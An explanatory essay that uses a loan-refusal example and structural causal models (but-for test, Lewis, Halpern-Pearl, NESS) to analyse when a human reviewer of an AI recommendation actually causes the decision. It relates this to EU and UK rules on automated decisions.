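# When does a human reviewer cause an AI-assisted decision?

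## What does a human reviewer do in an AI-assisted decision?

In an AI-assisted decision, a computer system analyses a case and recommends an outcome, and a person has some opportunity to accept or depart from it. This arrangement is common. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, mentions social benefits, medical diagnosis, recruitment and credit among the fields where organisations increasingly rely on automated systems (*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, 2025).

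Many laws and company policies treat the presence of a human reviewer as a sign that a person made the decision, or would have stopped a bad one. Sometimes that is true, but in other cases the reviewer clicks a button and the outcome would have been the same without her. The difference between these cases is a matter of actual causation, the relation between a particular event and another that it brought about.

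### A loan refusal

Take a lender whose system scores loan applications. For one applicant the system recommends refusal. A reviewer opens the case and clicks "approve", meaning that she approves the refusal, and the lender refuses the loan. Three variables describe what happened:

- S is 1 if the system recommends refusing the loan, and 0 if it does not.
- H is 1 if the reviewer approves the refusal, and 0 if she does not.
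- D is 1 if the lender refuses the loan, and 0 if it does not.

In this case all three are 1. The lender's log will record these values, but it won't show what H contributed to D. Depending on how the lender set up the process, the refusal may have required the reviewer's click, or the click may only have made it happen sooner.

In a gate, a decision takes effect (D = 1) only if the system recommends it (S = 1) and a human reviewer approves it (H = 1). The equation is D = S × H, since the product is 1 only when both factors are 1. If the reviewer goes on holiday, recommended refusals wait in her queue and no applicant hears anything.

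In a veto window, the refusal takes effect unless a person stops it in time. Another variable, V, is 1 if the reviewer stops the refusal before the deadline and 0 otherwise, so D = S × (1 − V). With this arrangement, refusals still go out if the reviewer is on holiday.

A gate with a timeout works as a veto window, though it looks like a gate on the reviewer's screen. The system asks for her approval, but if she doesn't respond within a set time, such as a day, it counts her silence as a yes. She can approve (H = 1, V = 0), reject (H = 0, V = 1) or do nothing (both 0). The equation is D = S × max(H, 1 − V), where "max" picks the larger of the two numbers. That number is 1 if she approves or does nothing and 0 if she rejects, as in a veto window. H therefore drops out of the equation. Her approval can change when the refusal goes out but not whether it does.

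| The system recommends refusal and the reviewer... | Gate | Veto window | Gate with a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| approves | refusal | refusal | refusal |
| does nothing | no refusal | refusal | refusal |
| rejects or stops it | no refusal | no refusal | no refusal |

The designs differ only in the middle row. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that this is a difference in kind. An older, influential scale of automation levels treats it as a small increase in the machine's authority, placing a computer that acts "if the human approves" at level 5 and one that allows a limited time for a veto at level 6. For Baum and Laux, the person's causal role changes between those levels, from a gate that the process needs to a switch that it can run without. On their account, a mandatory sign-off is a gate however routine it has become. In the timeout design, the process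 goes ahead if the reviewer does not respond in time, so the sign-off is not mandatory and the reviewer is a switch.

A reviewer's role also depends on the process. A lender might hold every refusal for a reviewer's approval but grant small loans automatically. The reviewer is then a gate for refusals and has no part in granting small loans. The equations above cover only refusals that the system recommends. They leave out, for instance, a reviewer's refusal of a loan that the system recommended granting, which is also an override because the reviewer's decision departs from the recommendation.

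### Approval and review

The approval is the act of signing, clicking or confirming. The review is the reviewer's own examination of the case, and the approval may or may not be based on it. H records only the approval.

Let F be 1 if the applicant's file, properly read, supports a refusal, and 0 otherwise. A reviewer who examines the file and acts on what she finds has the equation H = S × F, because she approves a recommended refusal only if the file supports it. A reviewer who approves whatever the system recommends has the equation H = S. This is rubber-stamping, which means approving without a review that could have changed the result. The same equation describes a reviewer who reads every page but never dares to override the system because her manager punishes overrides.

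If the file supports refusal, both reviewers approve the system's recommendation and the lender refuses the loan. The reviewers act differently only when an applicant's file does not support the recommendation.

A gate by itself therefore guarantees only that someone approves the decision. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, a 2025 paper on co-design workshops, draws on earlier work that sets four requirements for an effective overseer: causal power, epistemic access (she can understand what is going on), self-control and fitting intentions. The lender's approve button gives the reviewer causal power but does not help her meet the other three requirements. If she has thirty seconds per file and a score she cannot interpret, she has little basis for judging the decision. The EDPS goes further and treats a process as effectively automated if the operator accepts the output mainly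 because a machine produced it.

### One decision and many

Philosophers distinguish token (or actual) causation, which concerns particular events, from type causation, which concerns what happens in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) gives the examples of a drought that caused a famine (token) and drowsy driving, which causes crashes (type). Likewise, "Her approval caused this refusal" is a token claim, while "reviewers at this lender change outcomes" is a type claim.

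A reviewer's override rate is evidence about whether she examined a particular case, and sometimes the best evidence available, but it doesn't settle the question. Suppose she overrides four of every hundred refusals the system recommends. She doesn't always copy the system, but she may still have decided this applicant's case without reading the file. Likewise, a reviewer who overrides none of a hundred recommendations may have examined every case and agreed each time.

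Baum and Laux similarly define a person's role in a process, across all its possible outputs, separately from her role in one particular output. A reviewer with a gate is necessary for every refusal. A reviewer with a veto is not necessary for the process to run, but she is necessary for the outcomes she changes.

### Computing what would have happened

The equations above can be used to build a structural causal model, which is a set of variables with an equation for each that gives its value in terms of the others. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, separates exogenous variables, whose values come from outside the model, from endogenous variables, whose values the equations determine. He considers only models without feedback, where no variable influences itself through other variables. Given the exogenous values, one can then solve the equations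 in order and get exactly one result.

For the loan with a gate and a careful reviewer, the model is:

- S = 1 and F = 1 (from outside the model)
- H = S × F
- D = S × H

Solving the equations gives H = 1 and D = 1, which is what happened. Replacing the equation for H with H = 0, leaving the others unchanged and solving again shows what would have happened if the reviewer had not approved. S is still 1, so D = 1 × 0 = 0, and there is no refusal. In the gate with a timeout, the same replacement with V left at 0 gives D = 1 × max(0, 1) = 1, so the refusal still goes out.

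Because the other equations are left alone, supposing that the reviewer had not approved doesn't change what the system recommended, even though she always follows it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains that the equations run in one direction only, from the variables on the right to the one on the left. Replacing an equation, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl compares to surgery, changes one variable and the variables that depend on it, and leaves earlier variables as they were.

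The same method distinguishes approval from review. If we set F to 0, so that the file no longer supports refusal, then with the careful reviewer behind the gate, H becomes 0 and the lender does not refuse the loan. With the rubber-stamper, H = S = 1 and the lender still refuses. If we instead set H to 0 directly, the lender does not refuse the loan with either reviewer. A reviewer's approval can therefore make a difference to the decision even when she would have given it had the file been different.

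These causal conclusions are only as good as the model behind them. In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl accept that a causal claim holds only relative to a particular model, and they think the dispute should be about which model represents the situation better. In the lender's case, someone who bases the equations on the reviewer's screen, without knowing about the timeout, will model the reviewer as a gate and get the wrong answer.

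### What depends on the answer

Legal protection may depend on the reviewer. Data protection law in the EU and the UK attaches special safeguards to significant decisions that are "solely automated". Draft guidance from the British regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*), defines these as decisions without meaningful human involvement, and gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a significant effect. If the reviewer's click counts as meaningful involvement, those safeguards don't cover the applicant. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) think that most deployed systems probably fall outside the safeguards, and that the phrase "human in the loop" often reassures people without any evidence that the human has an effect.

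The EU's new consumer credit directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, gives consumers a right to human intervention whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing, according to the summary in the European Parliament's *Consumer credits* (2023). The lender must therefore provide human intervention on request even if a person reviewed the assessment.

The reviewer may also be blamed for the system's errors. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes a medical chatbot that recommends medicines a patient should not take, and a nurse who is blamed for failing to catch the error. The paper uses Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs responsibility when a larger system fails. Experiments suggest that onlookers are inclined to assign blame in this way. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues,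 2026) reports four studies about a two-member bank lending team that had made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants. Participants gave the human 7 to 14 points more responsibility, on a 100-point scale, when the teammate was an AI than when it was another person, even when they had to imagine themselves as the human. The scenarios did not indicate which member was at fault, so the extra responsibility cannot have come from evidence about who caused the error. These were imagined cases, and the size of the effect in a real bank is unknown.

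People do not judge causation only by what would have happened otherwise. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) describes a user who tells an AI to make money by hacking bank accounts, which it does. Participants rated the user as more of a cause than the AI, 82 against 62 out of 100, although their ratings of how much the outcome depended on each did not differ significantly. When the researchers swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and the human carried it out, participants again saw the human as more of a cause than an AI doing the same thing. The swapped version is closer to a reviewer acting on an AI's recommendation, though hacking bank accounts is very different from approving a form.

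Safety engineers may count the reviewer as one of the safeguards in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes human oversight as a safety layer within a larger scheme of risk management, one that cannot address every risk. The safety case needs an estimate of how often the reviewer would catch a wrong refusal. The applicant wants to know about his own refusal, and a good catch rate does not help him if she did not look at his file.

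### The competing answers

There is no agreed definition of actual causation to apply to the loan. Halpern writes that he knows of no way to argue convincingly that a definition is the "right" one, and that the most one can do is show it to be useful. The main candidates for when the reviewer causes the refusal are these:

- She causes it if the lender would not have refused the loan without her approval. Lawyers call this the but-for test, and philosophers call it counterfactual difference-making.
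- She causes it if the refusal depends on her approval once one holds certain other facts fixed, such as the fact that a waiting backup never acted.
- She causes it if a connected process runs from her approval to the refusal, whatever would have happened otherwise.
- She causes it if she could have stopped it and did not.
- She causes it, in the sense that matters for oversight, only if her own examination of the case could have led to another result.
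- She causes it to some degree, and the thing to work out is how much.

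## Would the decision have been different without the reviewer?

Under the but-for test, the reviewer causes the refusal if the lender would not have refused the loan without her. Philosophers and lawyers have good reasons to start with this test, but it is harder to apply to a reviewer than it looks, because we can imagine the decision without her in more than one way.

### The case for the but-for test

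The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits David Hume with the first explicit counterfactual definition of causation, in 1748. Hume had just defined causation as a regularity in which things like the cause are always followed by things like the effect. He then added, as if it were the same thought, "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed".

Hume's two definitions can give different answers. Suppose the "approve" button on the reviewer's screen does nothing. She presses it for every refusal the system recommends, and a minute later the refusal goes out. Refusals always follow her clicks, so the clicks look like causes by the first definition, but they are not causes by the second because the refusals would have gone out anyway.

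In *Causation*, the philosopher David Lewis (1973) argued that regularity theories tend to confuse causes with side effects of this sort. Here, the recommendation produces both the click and the refusal. Lewis built instead on Hume's second definition. In his analysis, one event depends causally on an earlier one if it would have occurred with the earlier event and would not have occurred without it. When both events happened, the first condition is automatically met, so only the second needs checking.

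Lewis tests a counterfactual by considering the smallest departure from what happened. Usually that means keeping history the same until just before the event, then removing the event. In the loan equations, we do this by setting H to 0 and leaving S and F unchanged, so in a gate the refusal depends on the reviewer's approval.

Lewis held that dependence is enough for causation, but not that causation always requires it. Andreas and Günther, in *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts*, list many later theories that also treat dependence as enough. They think cases with backups or joint causes refute the claim that causation always requires dependence. A "yes" from the but-for test is therefore more reliable evidence that the reviewer caused the decision than a "no" is that the reviewer didn't.

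The answer can be "yes" for both the reviewer and the system. Lewis was analysing what makes something one of the causes of an event, and he did not address which of them deserves to be called *the* cause. In the gate, D = S × H, so setting either S or H to 0 prevents the refusal, and both the recommendation and the approval pass this test.

The test also fits the practical reasons for caring about causes. Maudlin (2004) points out that we often want to know what caused an event so that we can prevent similar events or bring them about. James Woodward and other philosophers centre their theories on this idea, treating a cause as something one could change in order to change its effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* surveys these theories. On such a view, the lender could find out whether approvals matter by withholding them from a random sample of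 recommended refusals and seeing which refusals still go out.

The sample has to be random because a reviewer who chose the cases herself might pick weak recommendations that the lender was about to drop anyway. The change must also affect the outcome only through the approval. If withholding an approval alerted a manager, who then cancelled the refusal, the experiment would have measured the manager's effect. The encyclopedia gives the parallel example of a useless drug that seems to work because taking it has a placebo effect.

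The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes the but-for test as by far the dominant explicit test of factual causation in both tort and criminal cases. According to the entry, the test is appealing because if we blame people more for causing harm than for merely risking it, we should care whether the harm would have happened anyway.

People's everyday causal judgements often follow the test too. *Counterfactual simulation in causal cognition* (Gerstenberg, 2024) describes an experiment with 18 animations of colliding balls. One group of participants judged whether ball A caused ball B to go through an opening, and another judged whether B would have missed without A. The two sets of answers correlated at 0.96. Other animations showed identical collisions and differed only in what would have happened without A, and participants' causal judgements changed accordingly.

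Gerstenberg adds that when the cause is a person, it is less obvious what alternative to imagine. We can imagine that she wasn't there, that she had a different intention, or that somebody else was in her place. He leaves open which of these matters most.

### What to take away

Lawyers know this problem from a case in which a crewman fell off a tugboat and drowned, with no life preserver to throw to him. Suppose it was missing because the defendant had destroyed it. To apply the but-for test, we remove that act, but we must also decide what to put in its place, a question raised in the encyclopedia's entry on law. The man might have lived if an intact life preserver had been on deck, but he would still have drowned if heavy seas had destroyed it instead.

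*The Non-occurrence of Events* (2016) examines the same difficulty in Lewis's theory. The smallest change that removes an event may be to swap it for a near copy. If Socrates had drunk slightly less hemlock, he would not have drunk exactly the dose he did, but he would still have died. Lewis later replied that we should imagine the event "completely and cleanly excised from history". Taken literally, that would leave a hole in the world where Socrates had been. The paper's solution is to remove only the features essential to the event in the context and keep everything else as close to reality as possible.

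To ask whether the decision would have been different without the reviewer, we have to choose which part of her role to remove. Imagining that she clicked one second later would not answer the question. If her approval is the essential part, we remove it, and in a system that requires approval before a decision is sent, the refusal does not go out. If her examination of the file is the essential part, we remove that and keep the approval, as if a script had copied the recommendation.

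Negligence lawyers use another alternative. In Robertson's (2009) procedure, one identifies the injury and the careless conduct, imagines that conduct corrected just enough to be careful, with nothing else changed, and asks whether the injury would probably have been avoided. A rubber-stamper's careless conduct is approving without reading the file. With that corrected, she reads the file but may still approve the decision.

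### Three comparisons

So there are three things we might put in the reviewer's place: nothing, a script, or another competent reviewer. In the loan equations, each one replaces the equation for H and leaves the rest alone:

- Nobody approves: H = 0
- A script approves whatever the system recommends: H = S
- Another competent reviewer reads the file and acts on it: H = S × F

The table applies them to a gate (D = S × H) in which the system has recommended refusal (S = 1).

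| Actual reviewer and file | What happened | Nobody approves | Script | Another competent reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubber-stamper, file supports refusal | refusal | no refusal | refusal | refusal |
| Rubber-stamper, file does not support it | refusal | no refusal | refusal | no refusal |
| Careful reviewer, file supports refusal | refusal | no refusal | refusal | refusal |
| Careful reviewer, file does not support it | no refusal | no refusal | refusal | no refusal |

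A refusal can't be issued without an approval, so every approval that led to a refusal passes the but-for test. This is true even if the reviewer merely rubber-stamped the decision, and it would be true if a script had approved it automatically. Passing this version of the test is therefore no evidence that anybody exercised judgement.

The rubber-stamper never changes the decision a script would have produced. The careful reviewer changes it only when the file does not support the recommendation, by stopping a refusal that the script would have let through.

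Comparing the reviewer with another competent reviewer picks out a different case, in which a rubber-stamper approved a refusal that should not have been made. If she had done her job, the refusal would not have gone out, so by Robertson's procedure her failure to read the file caused it. Where the file did support refusal, her failure was just as bad, but the decision would have been the same without it.

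It may be hard to prove what the reviewer would have decided if she had read the file properly, especially if it was borderline. Shavell (2024), in *An Alternative to the Basic Causal Requirement for Liability*, worries that this difficulty weakens the law's power to discourage negligence. Courts ordinarily ask whether a speeding driver would have had the accident at the speed limit. Shavell proposes asking whether it would have happened if the driver had not been driving at all. For a careless reviewer, the equivalent question is what would have happened if nobody had approved. The answer would be much easier to prove, but this test would also make her or the lender liable for refusals that any competent reviewer would have approved.

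The equation for the competent reviewer also oversimplifies by assuming that each file has one correct reading. Two conscientious people can disagree about an applicant with a short credit history, and whether the reviewer made a difference then depends on which colleague we imagine in her place.

People take replacements into account when they assign responsibility. In an experiment in *If not me, then who?* (Wu and Gerstenberg, 2024), a carpenter, a blacksmith and a tailor built a ship together, and the village had up to three spare workers of each trade. Participants gave a worker less responsibility the more spares there were. The paper's model calculates the chance that at least one of n spares would have been available as 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance for each. If p is 0.5, the result is 0.5 with one spare, 0.75 with two and 0.875 with three. Each additional spare raises this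 chance by less, and the participants' ratings followed the same pattern.

The effect was modest, though. Under the fitted model, even a worker certain to be replaced would lose only about 28 points out of 100. Participants who judged gears in a machine responded similarly. Wu and Gerstenberg's later *Corrigendum to 'If not me, then who?'* states that the researchers had not randomly assigned participants to judge workers or gears. This weakens the comparison between those groups, but not the evidence for the effect of spares within each. Participants also rated responsibility for a success, and they may judge a wrongly refused loan differently.

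### Refusal rather than what?

D = 0 is also ambiguous. It means that the lender does not refuse the loan, but the applicant may have received the money or may still be waiting for an answer. In a gate, if nobody approves the refusal, the applicant is still waiting. The reviewer's click then made the difference between a refusal and a longer wait, but the applicant cares about the difference between a refusal and a loan.

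Contrastive accounts of causation deal with both ambiguities by making the alternatives part of the causal claim. In a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy example adapted from the philosopher Fred Dretske, Susan steals a bike from a shop whose security catches every thief. Her *stealing* the bike rather than buying it caused her arrest, but her stealing the *bike* rather than a canoe did not, because she would have been arrested for stealing the canoe too.

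Some versions name an alternative only for the cause or only for the effect. Jonathan Schaffer names both, so that a full causal claim has the form "c rather than C* causes e rather than E*". Until someone supplies the alternatives, the claim is incomplete. If we assume that the lender grants the loan when a reviewer overrides a refusal, three complete claims about the rubber-stamper are:

- Her approval, rather than no approval, caused a refusal rather than a longer wait. This is true of every refusal she approves in a gate.
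- Her approval, rather than a script's, caused a refusal rather than a loan. This is always false.
- Her approval, rather than a competent reviewer's decision, caused a refusal rather than a loan. This is true if the file did not support refusal.

The lender can therefore truthfully say that no refusal goes out without a human decision, even though the applicant is also right that a script would have done the same.

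Sometimes even "rather than not approving" is too vague. According to *Causation and contrast classes*, a contrastive claim is well defined only if all the alternatives to the cause are related to the effect in the right way, or none are. The gate with a timeout fails this condition, because the refusal would still have gone out if the reviewer had done nothing, but not if she had rejected it. So there is no single answer to whether her approving "rather than not approving" caused the refusal.

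Some philosophers explain examples like Susan's without contrastivism. Dretske himself concluded that causes are finer-grained than ordinary events, and others think the examples are about causal explanation rather than causation itself. I don't think these disagreements change the result for the loan.

 Treating the approval and the review as two separate causes, and removing one at a time, gives the same answers as the table.

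Who chooses the alternative matters more. *Contrastive causation in the law* (Schaffer, 2010) argues that the law already relies on contrasts, because a court compares the harm with a specific outcome in which the claimant came off better. *Contrastive Causation in Genetics and in Physics* (Weber and De Bal, 2015) reports Schaffer's advice that lawyers and judges should treat causation as a relation with four places, not two. *Fact and Law in the Causal Inquiry* (Broadbent, 2009) also defends a contrastive account, and holds that what counts as a factual cause is partly a legal question. If so, a rule that requires a human to "make" the decision should also specify the alternative. Otherwise, a lender whose process requires a reviewer's signature can choose a comparison under which every signature counts as a cause.

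### The careful reviewer who agrees

When the file supports refusal, the table has identical rows for the careful reviewer and the rubber-stamper. This looks like a serious objection to the script comparison. If a review counts only when it changes the outcome, a careful reviewer contributes nothing whenever she rightly agrees with the system, so she contributes less as the system improves, however hard she works. A rule based on this comparison might even encourage reviewers to override good recommendations to prove they were paying attention.

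The usual reply is that she would have made a difference if the recommendation had been wrong. With F at 0 and S still at 1, she would not have approved the refusal, but the rubber-stamper would have. S has to stay fixed because, with a different file, an accurate system might not have recommended refusal, and then neither reviewer would have had a refusal to approve.

Lewis's paper supports the reply. He observes that a working barometer's reading depends on the air pressure across a range of possible pressures. A barometer with a stuck needle may show the correct pressure today, but it would have shown the same number in a storm. Lewis similarly describes control as a double dependence, in which the outcome depends on what a person does, and what the person does depends on which outcome they want, again across a fairly wide range of alternatives.

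The reply shows that the careful reviewer made this particular refusal depend on the evidence about the applicant, even though that evidence happened to agree with the system. If the file had been different and the recommendation the same, the lender would not have refused the loan, which is a fact about this decision and not just about her general habits. The file therefore passes the but-for test as a cause of the refusal when she is the reviewer, but not when the rubber-stamper is. The reply doesn't prove that her examination changed the refusal, because a script in her place would have produced the same one.

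A decision can depend only partly on the reviewer. She might notice a misread salary but be unable to detect that the score penalises applicants from certain postcodes, in which case she controls only the first kind of error. Both halves of Lewis's double dependence must also hold. A reviewer whose button does nothing lacks the first half, however carefully she reads, and one who never dares to override lacks the second.

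It is also hard to know what the reviewer would have done with a different file. The tugboat case raised the same problem, since it was unclear whether anyone would have thrown a life preserver in time, and far enough, even if there had been one on board. When a reviewer agrees with the system, her approval looks the same whether or not she would have caught an error. Evidence of what she would have done has to come from elsewhere, such as her notes on the case or her record of overriding other recommendations.

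## What if the same decision would have been made anyway?

A reviewer can refuse a loan on evidence she found herself and still fail the but-for test, because another person or system would have refused it anyway. Lewis, in *Causation as Influence* (2000), calls this redundant causation. Two potential causes are present, and either would have produced the effect without the other, so the effect depends on neither. Most philosophers conclude that something can cause an effect that would have happened without it. *Preemption and the Counterfactual Analysis of Causation* (1999) is an unusual defence of the but-for test against these cases.

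### Four redundant refusals

In overdetermination, the two causes play symmetrical roles. Suppose a lender refuses a loan if either the system or the reviewer finds fraud, and on one application both do. Let A be 1 if the system finds fraud, R be 1 if the reviewer does, and D be 1 if the lender refuses, so that D = max(A, R). Here A and R are both 1, and setting either one to 0 leaves D at 1 because the other is still 1. Neither finding therefore passes the but-for test, although the lender had no other reason to refuse.

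In early preemption, a backup is waiting but never starts. Suppose the reviewer can refuse loans on her own authority. If she rejects the system's recommendation to refuse, the file goes to a colleague who always follows the system. H is 1 if she refuses the loan, L is 1 if her refusal reaches the department that writes to applicants, and C is 1 if the colleague refuses it. The equations are:

- S = 1
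- L = H
- C = S × (1 − H)
- D = max(L, C)

She refuses, so H = 1, L = 1, C = 0 and D = 1. If we set H to 0, C becomes 1 and the applicant still gets a refusal. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (Beckers, 2020) uses a stock example with the same structure, in which a trainee assassin shoots the victim while his supervisor stands by in case he loses his nerve.

Late preemption is a race. The reviewer and an automatic fraud screen each send an order to refuse the same loan. Hers arrives a minute earlier and closes the file, so the screen's order finds nothing left to close. Let R and A now be 1 if the reviewer and the screen send their orders, and let X and Y be 1 if her order and the screen's order, respectively, close the file:

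- X = R
- Y = A × (1 − X)
- D = max(X, Y)

In Lewis's version, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's gets there first. Unlike in early preemption, the backup cause, Billy's throw, is already under way, and it fails to break the bottle only because Suzy's rock has already broken it.

In trumping, one cause overrides another without interrupting it. Lewis, who credits the discovery to Jonathan Schaffer, describes a sergeant and a major who shout "Advance!" at the same moment. The soldiers obey the senior officer, so they advance because of the major's order. In the loan example, suppose the reviewer and the system both instruct the lender to refuse, and the reviewer's instruction outranks the system's. The lender refuses if the reviewer instructs it to, or if the system does and the reviewer gives no instruction, so D = max(R, A × (1 − R)). This formula has the same value as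 max(A, R), the equation for overdetermination, for every combination of A and R.

### Lewis's chains and influence

Lewis's 1973 theory already allowed for causes that fail the but-for test. He defined a causal chain as a sequence of actual events in which each depends causally on the one before. One event causes another if a chain leads from the first to the second, even if the second does not depend on the first.

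This gives the expected answer for the reviewer with a waiting colleague. The chain runs from her refusal (H) to its arrival at the letters department (L) and on to the lender's refusal (D):

1. L depends on H, because setting H to 0 makes L = 0.
2. D depends on L. If we set L to 0 and leave H at 1, the colleague still has no file, so C = 0 and D = 0.

In the second step, we imagine that she refused but her message got lost. If we instead assumed that the message was missing because she never refused, we would also have to assume that the colleague received the file, and the dependence would disappear.

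In the race, no such chain exists. If her order had not closed the file, the screen's order would have closed it a minute later, so D does not depend on X. The chain theory also implies that neither fraud finding is a cause in the overdetermination case, since D depends on neither. This did not trouble Lewis, who thought common sense gives no firm verdict on symmetrical cases, except that both candidates are causes or neither is. Andreas and Günther agree with the philosophers who find it puzzling to say that neither is a cause.

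By 2000 Lewis had changed his mind about how to handle the race. Her order made the refusal happen a minute earlier than it otherwise would have. Lewis pointed out that people ordinarily say the same event could have happened slightly later, so on his view a refusal at 5.01 p.m. could be the same event as one at 5.00 p.m. He widened the kind of dependence that counts toward causation to include when and how an event happens, as well as whether it does.

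The resulting account defines causation as a chain of influence. One event influences another if a substantial range of alterations to the first, none too far from what actually happened, would have led to different alterations to the second. An alteration of an event is a version of it, or a very similar event in its place, that differs slightly in time or manner. This account handles trumping well. If the reviewer had instead told the lender to offer a smaller loan, the lender would have done so. If the system had told the lender to do this, the lender would still have followed the reviewer and refused.

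If causation is influence, however, a great many things count as causes. Lewis's own example is a poisoned man who dies later than he otherwise would have because he had eaten dinner. The dinner alters the death, but few people would call it a cause. A slow internet connection that delays a refusal by two seconds would likewise count as a cause of the refusal. Lewis replied that we may neglect tiny differences, but then noticed that a genuine cause may also make only a tiny difference, as when the two orders arrive almost together. He settled for comparing the differences, which makes her order the cause because it made much more difference than the screen's.

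Andreas and Günther object that the theory still counts preempted backups as causes. For instance, if the screen had sent its order two minutes earlier, that order would have taken effect first and changed the time of the refusal. *Trumping the causal influence account of causation* (2009) gives another counterexample, based on a variant of Lewis's own soldiers example. Jovanovic (2025), in *Frankfurt style counterexamples to influence theory of causation*, tests the theory on cases derived from Harry Frankfurt's work on moral responsibility, in which a standby would have stepped in.

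The main worry for oversight is that a reviewer can count as influencing a decision by doing very little. A click that sends a refusal on Tuesday instead of Wednesday counts as influence, even if nothing she could have found in the file would have changed the result.

### Halpern and Pearl's definition

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl took another route, which was to look for dependence that redundancy hides. Their original definition of 2001, as Halpern restates it, has three conditions:

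- The cause and the effect both happened.
- Under some setting of other variables, which may differ from their actual values, changing the cause would remove the effect. Under the same setting, the effect must still occur if the cause keeps its actual value, even when any of the remaining variables return to their actual values.
- The cause includes nothing superfluous.

In the case of the two fraud findings, we can set A to 0, as if the system had found nothing. D is then 0 when R = 0 and 1 when R = 1, so the reviewer's finding is a cause. Setting R to 0 shows in the same way that the system's finding is also a cause.

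The race shows why the middle condition has a second half. To test the screen's order, we set R to 0, so that the reviewer sends nothing. The refusal then depends on the screen. But the screen's order did not close the file, so we must also check what happens when we return Y to its actual value of 0. With R and Y both at 0, the lender doesn't refuse the loan even though the screen sent its order. The screen therefore fails the test, and the reviewer passes.

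The original definition still counted some strange things as causes. In one example, A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C uses his own gun to kill a prisoner. The definition counted A's loading of B's gun as a cause of the death. Halpern and Pearl tightened the second half of the middle condition in 2005 to exclude this, and in 2015 Halpern replaced the whole condition with a simpler one. His modified definition allows other variables to be held fixed only at their actual values.

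The calculation for the reviewer with a waiting colleague is now short:

1. Hold C at 0, since the colleague did not in fact refuse the loan.
2. Set H to 0, so L = 0.
3. D = max(0, 0) = 0, so her refusal is a cause.

The result is different under overdetermination. The system did find fraud, so we can no longer set A to 0 while testing R. Changing R alone never removes the refusal, but changing A and R together does, so the pair of findings is the cause and each finding is only part of it. Halpern suggests that what people ordinarily call causes are often parts of causes in this sense. To assess how large a part each plays, he points to separate measures of degree of responsibility.

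The result can also depend on how detailed the model is. Suppose the lender's records distinguish refusals for "system finding only", "reviewer finding only" and "both findings". If we add a variable for each category and hold the first two at their actual value of 0, removing the reviewer's finding removes the refusal, so her finding is a full cause. Halpern defends this because including these variables indicates an interest in how the outcome came about. For a regulator, the problem is that a lender could turn part of a cause into a full cause by adding columns to a log.

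### The NESS test

Richard Wright's NESS test is a legal alternative to the but-for test. Under it, a condition is a cause if it was a necessary element of a sufficient set. The conditions in such a set all actually held and were together enough for the effect, but would not have been enough without the condition in question. This test is easier to satisfy than the but-for test because the condition has to be necessary only for the set to be sufficient, not for the effect to occur.

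In overdetermination, the set containing only the reviewer's finding, R = 1, is enough for the refusal. Removing R = 1 leaves an empty set, which does not guarantee the refusal, so the reviewer's finding is a cause. The system's finding is a cause for the same reason, even though each finding made the other redundant.

The difficulty is in defining "sufficient". *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) discusses a victim who is poisoned but then shot dead before the poison can kill her. The poison and the circumstances in which she took it seem to be a sufficient set for her death, even though the poison did not kill her. Wright answers that a set must complete an actual causal law, step by step. Beckers formalises this with structural equations. In this account, a condition is a direct cause if it is a necessary element of a set that is enough for the next variable, and causation is a chain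 of direct causes.

In the race, when the reviewer sends the order, that is enough for the order to close the file (X = 1), and its closing the file is enough for the refusal. No such chain links the screen to the refusal, because the screen's order never closed the file.

Causal chains create another problem. Suppose the reviewer with the waiting colleague rejects the recommendation to refuse the loan and tries to grant it. The colleague then receives the file, follows the system and refuses. The reviewer's rejection (H = 0) and the recommendation (S = 1) are together enough for the colleague's refusal, but the recommendation alone is not. The colleague's refusal is enough for the lender's. By the NESS test, the reviewer therefore caused the refusal of a loan she tried to grant, and she would also have caused it by refusing the loan herself. Lewis's 1973 account of causal chains gives the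 same result.

Beckers finds a similar verdict unacceptable in the rock-throwing case, where Suzy's *not* throwing would count as a cause of the bottle's shattering. His own version of NESS also requires that some alternative to the cause would not have produced the effect by the same route or part of it. This resolves the rock-throwing case, but not the case of the reviewer whose refusal goes through the letters department, because her refusal and her rejection lead to the letter by separate routes.

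### Silence or rejection?

In the gate with a timeout, the outcome would have been different if the reviewer had rejected, but not if she had stayed silent. Whether her approval is a but-for cause therefore depends on which alternatives the model includes. Halpern's definition requires only that *some* alternative value would have removed the effect. If the model includes rejection, her approval is a but-for cause, however unlikely she was to reject. If the model allows only approval and silence, it is not. Both models can describe the software correctly, so choosing between them means deciding which of her options matter.

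Even when her approval is compared with silence, it can still count as a cause under several theories. Let P be 1 if her click sends the refusal and T be 1 if the timer does. Approval sets P to 1 and T to 0, silence does the reverse, and D = max(P, T). If we hold T at its actual value of 0 and suppose that she stayed silent, neither the click nor the timer sends the refusal, so D = 0. Her approval therefore caused the refusal under the modified definition.

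A railway example by Ned Hall has the same structure. An engineer flips a switch, so a train takes the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin further on, and the train arrives anyway. Most people deny that flipping the switch caused the arrival. Halpern shows that, under his definition, the flip is not a cause if one variable records which track the train took, but is a cause if each track has its own variable. The timeout calculation used a variable for each route. With a single variable for "who sent it", her approval would not have been a cause.

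### An error that was never going to occur

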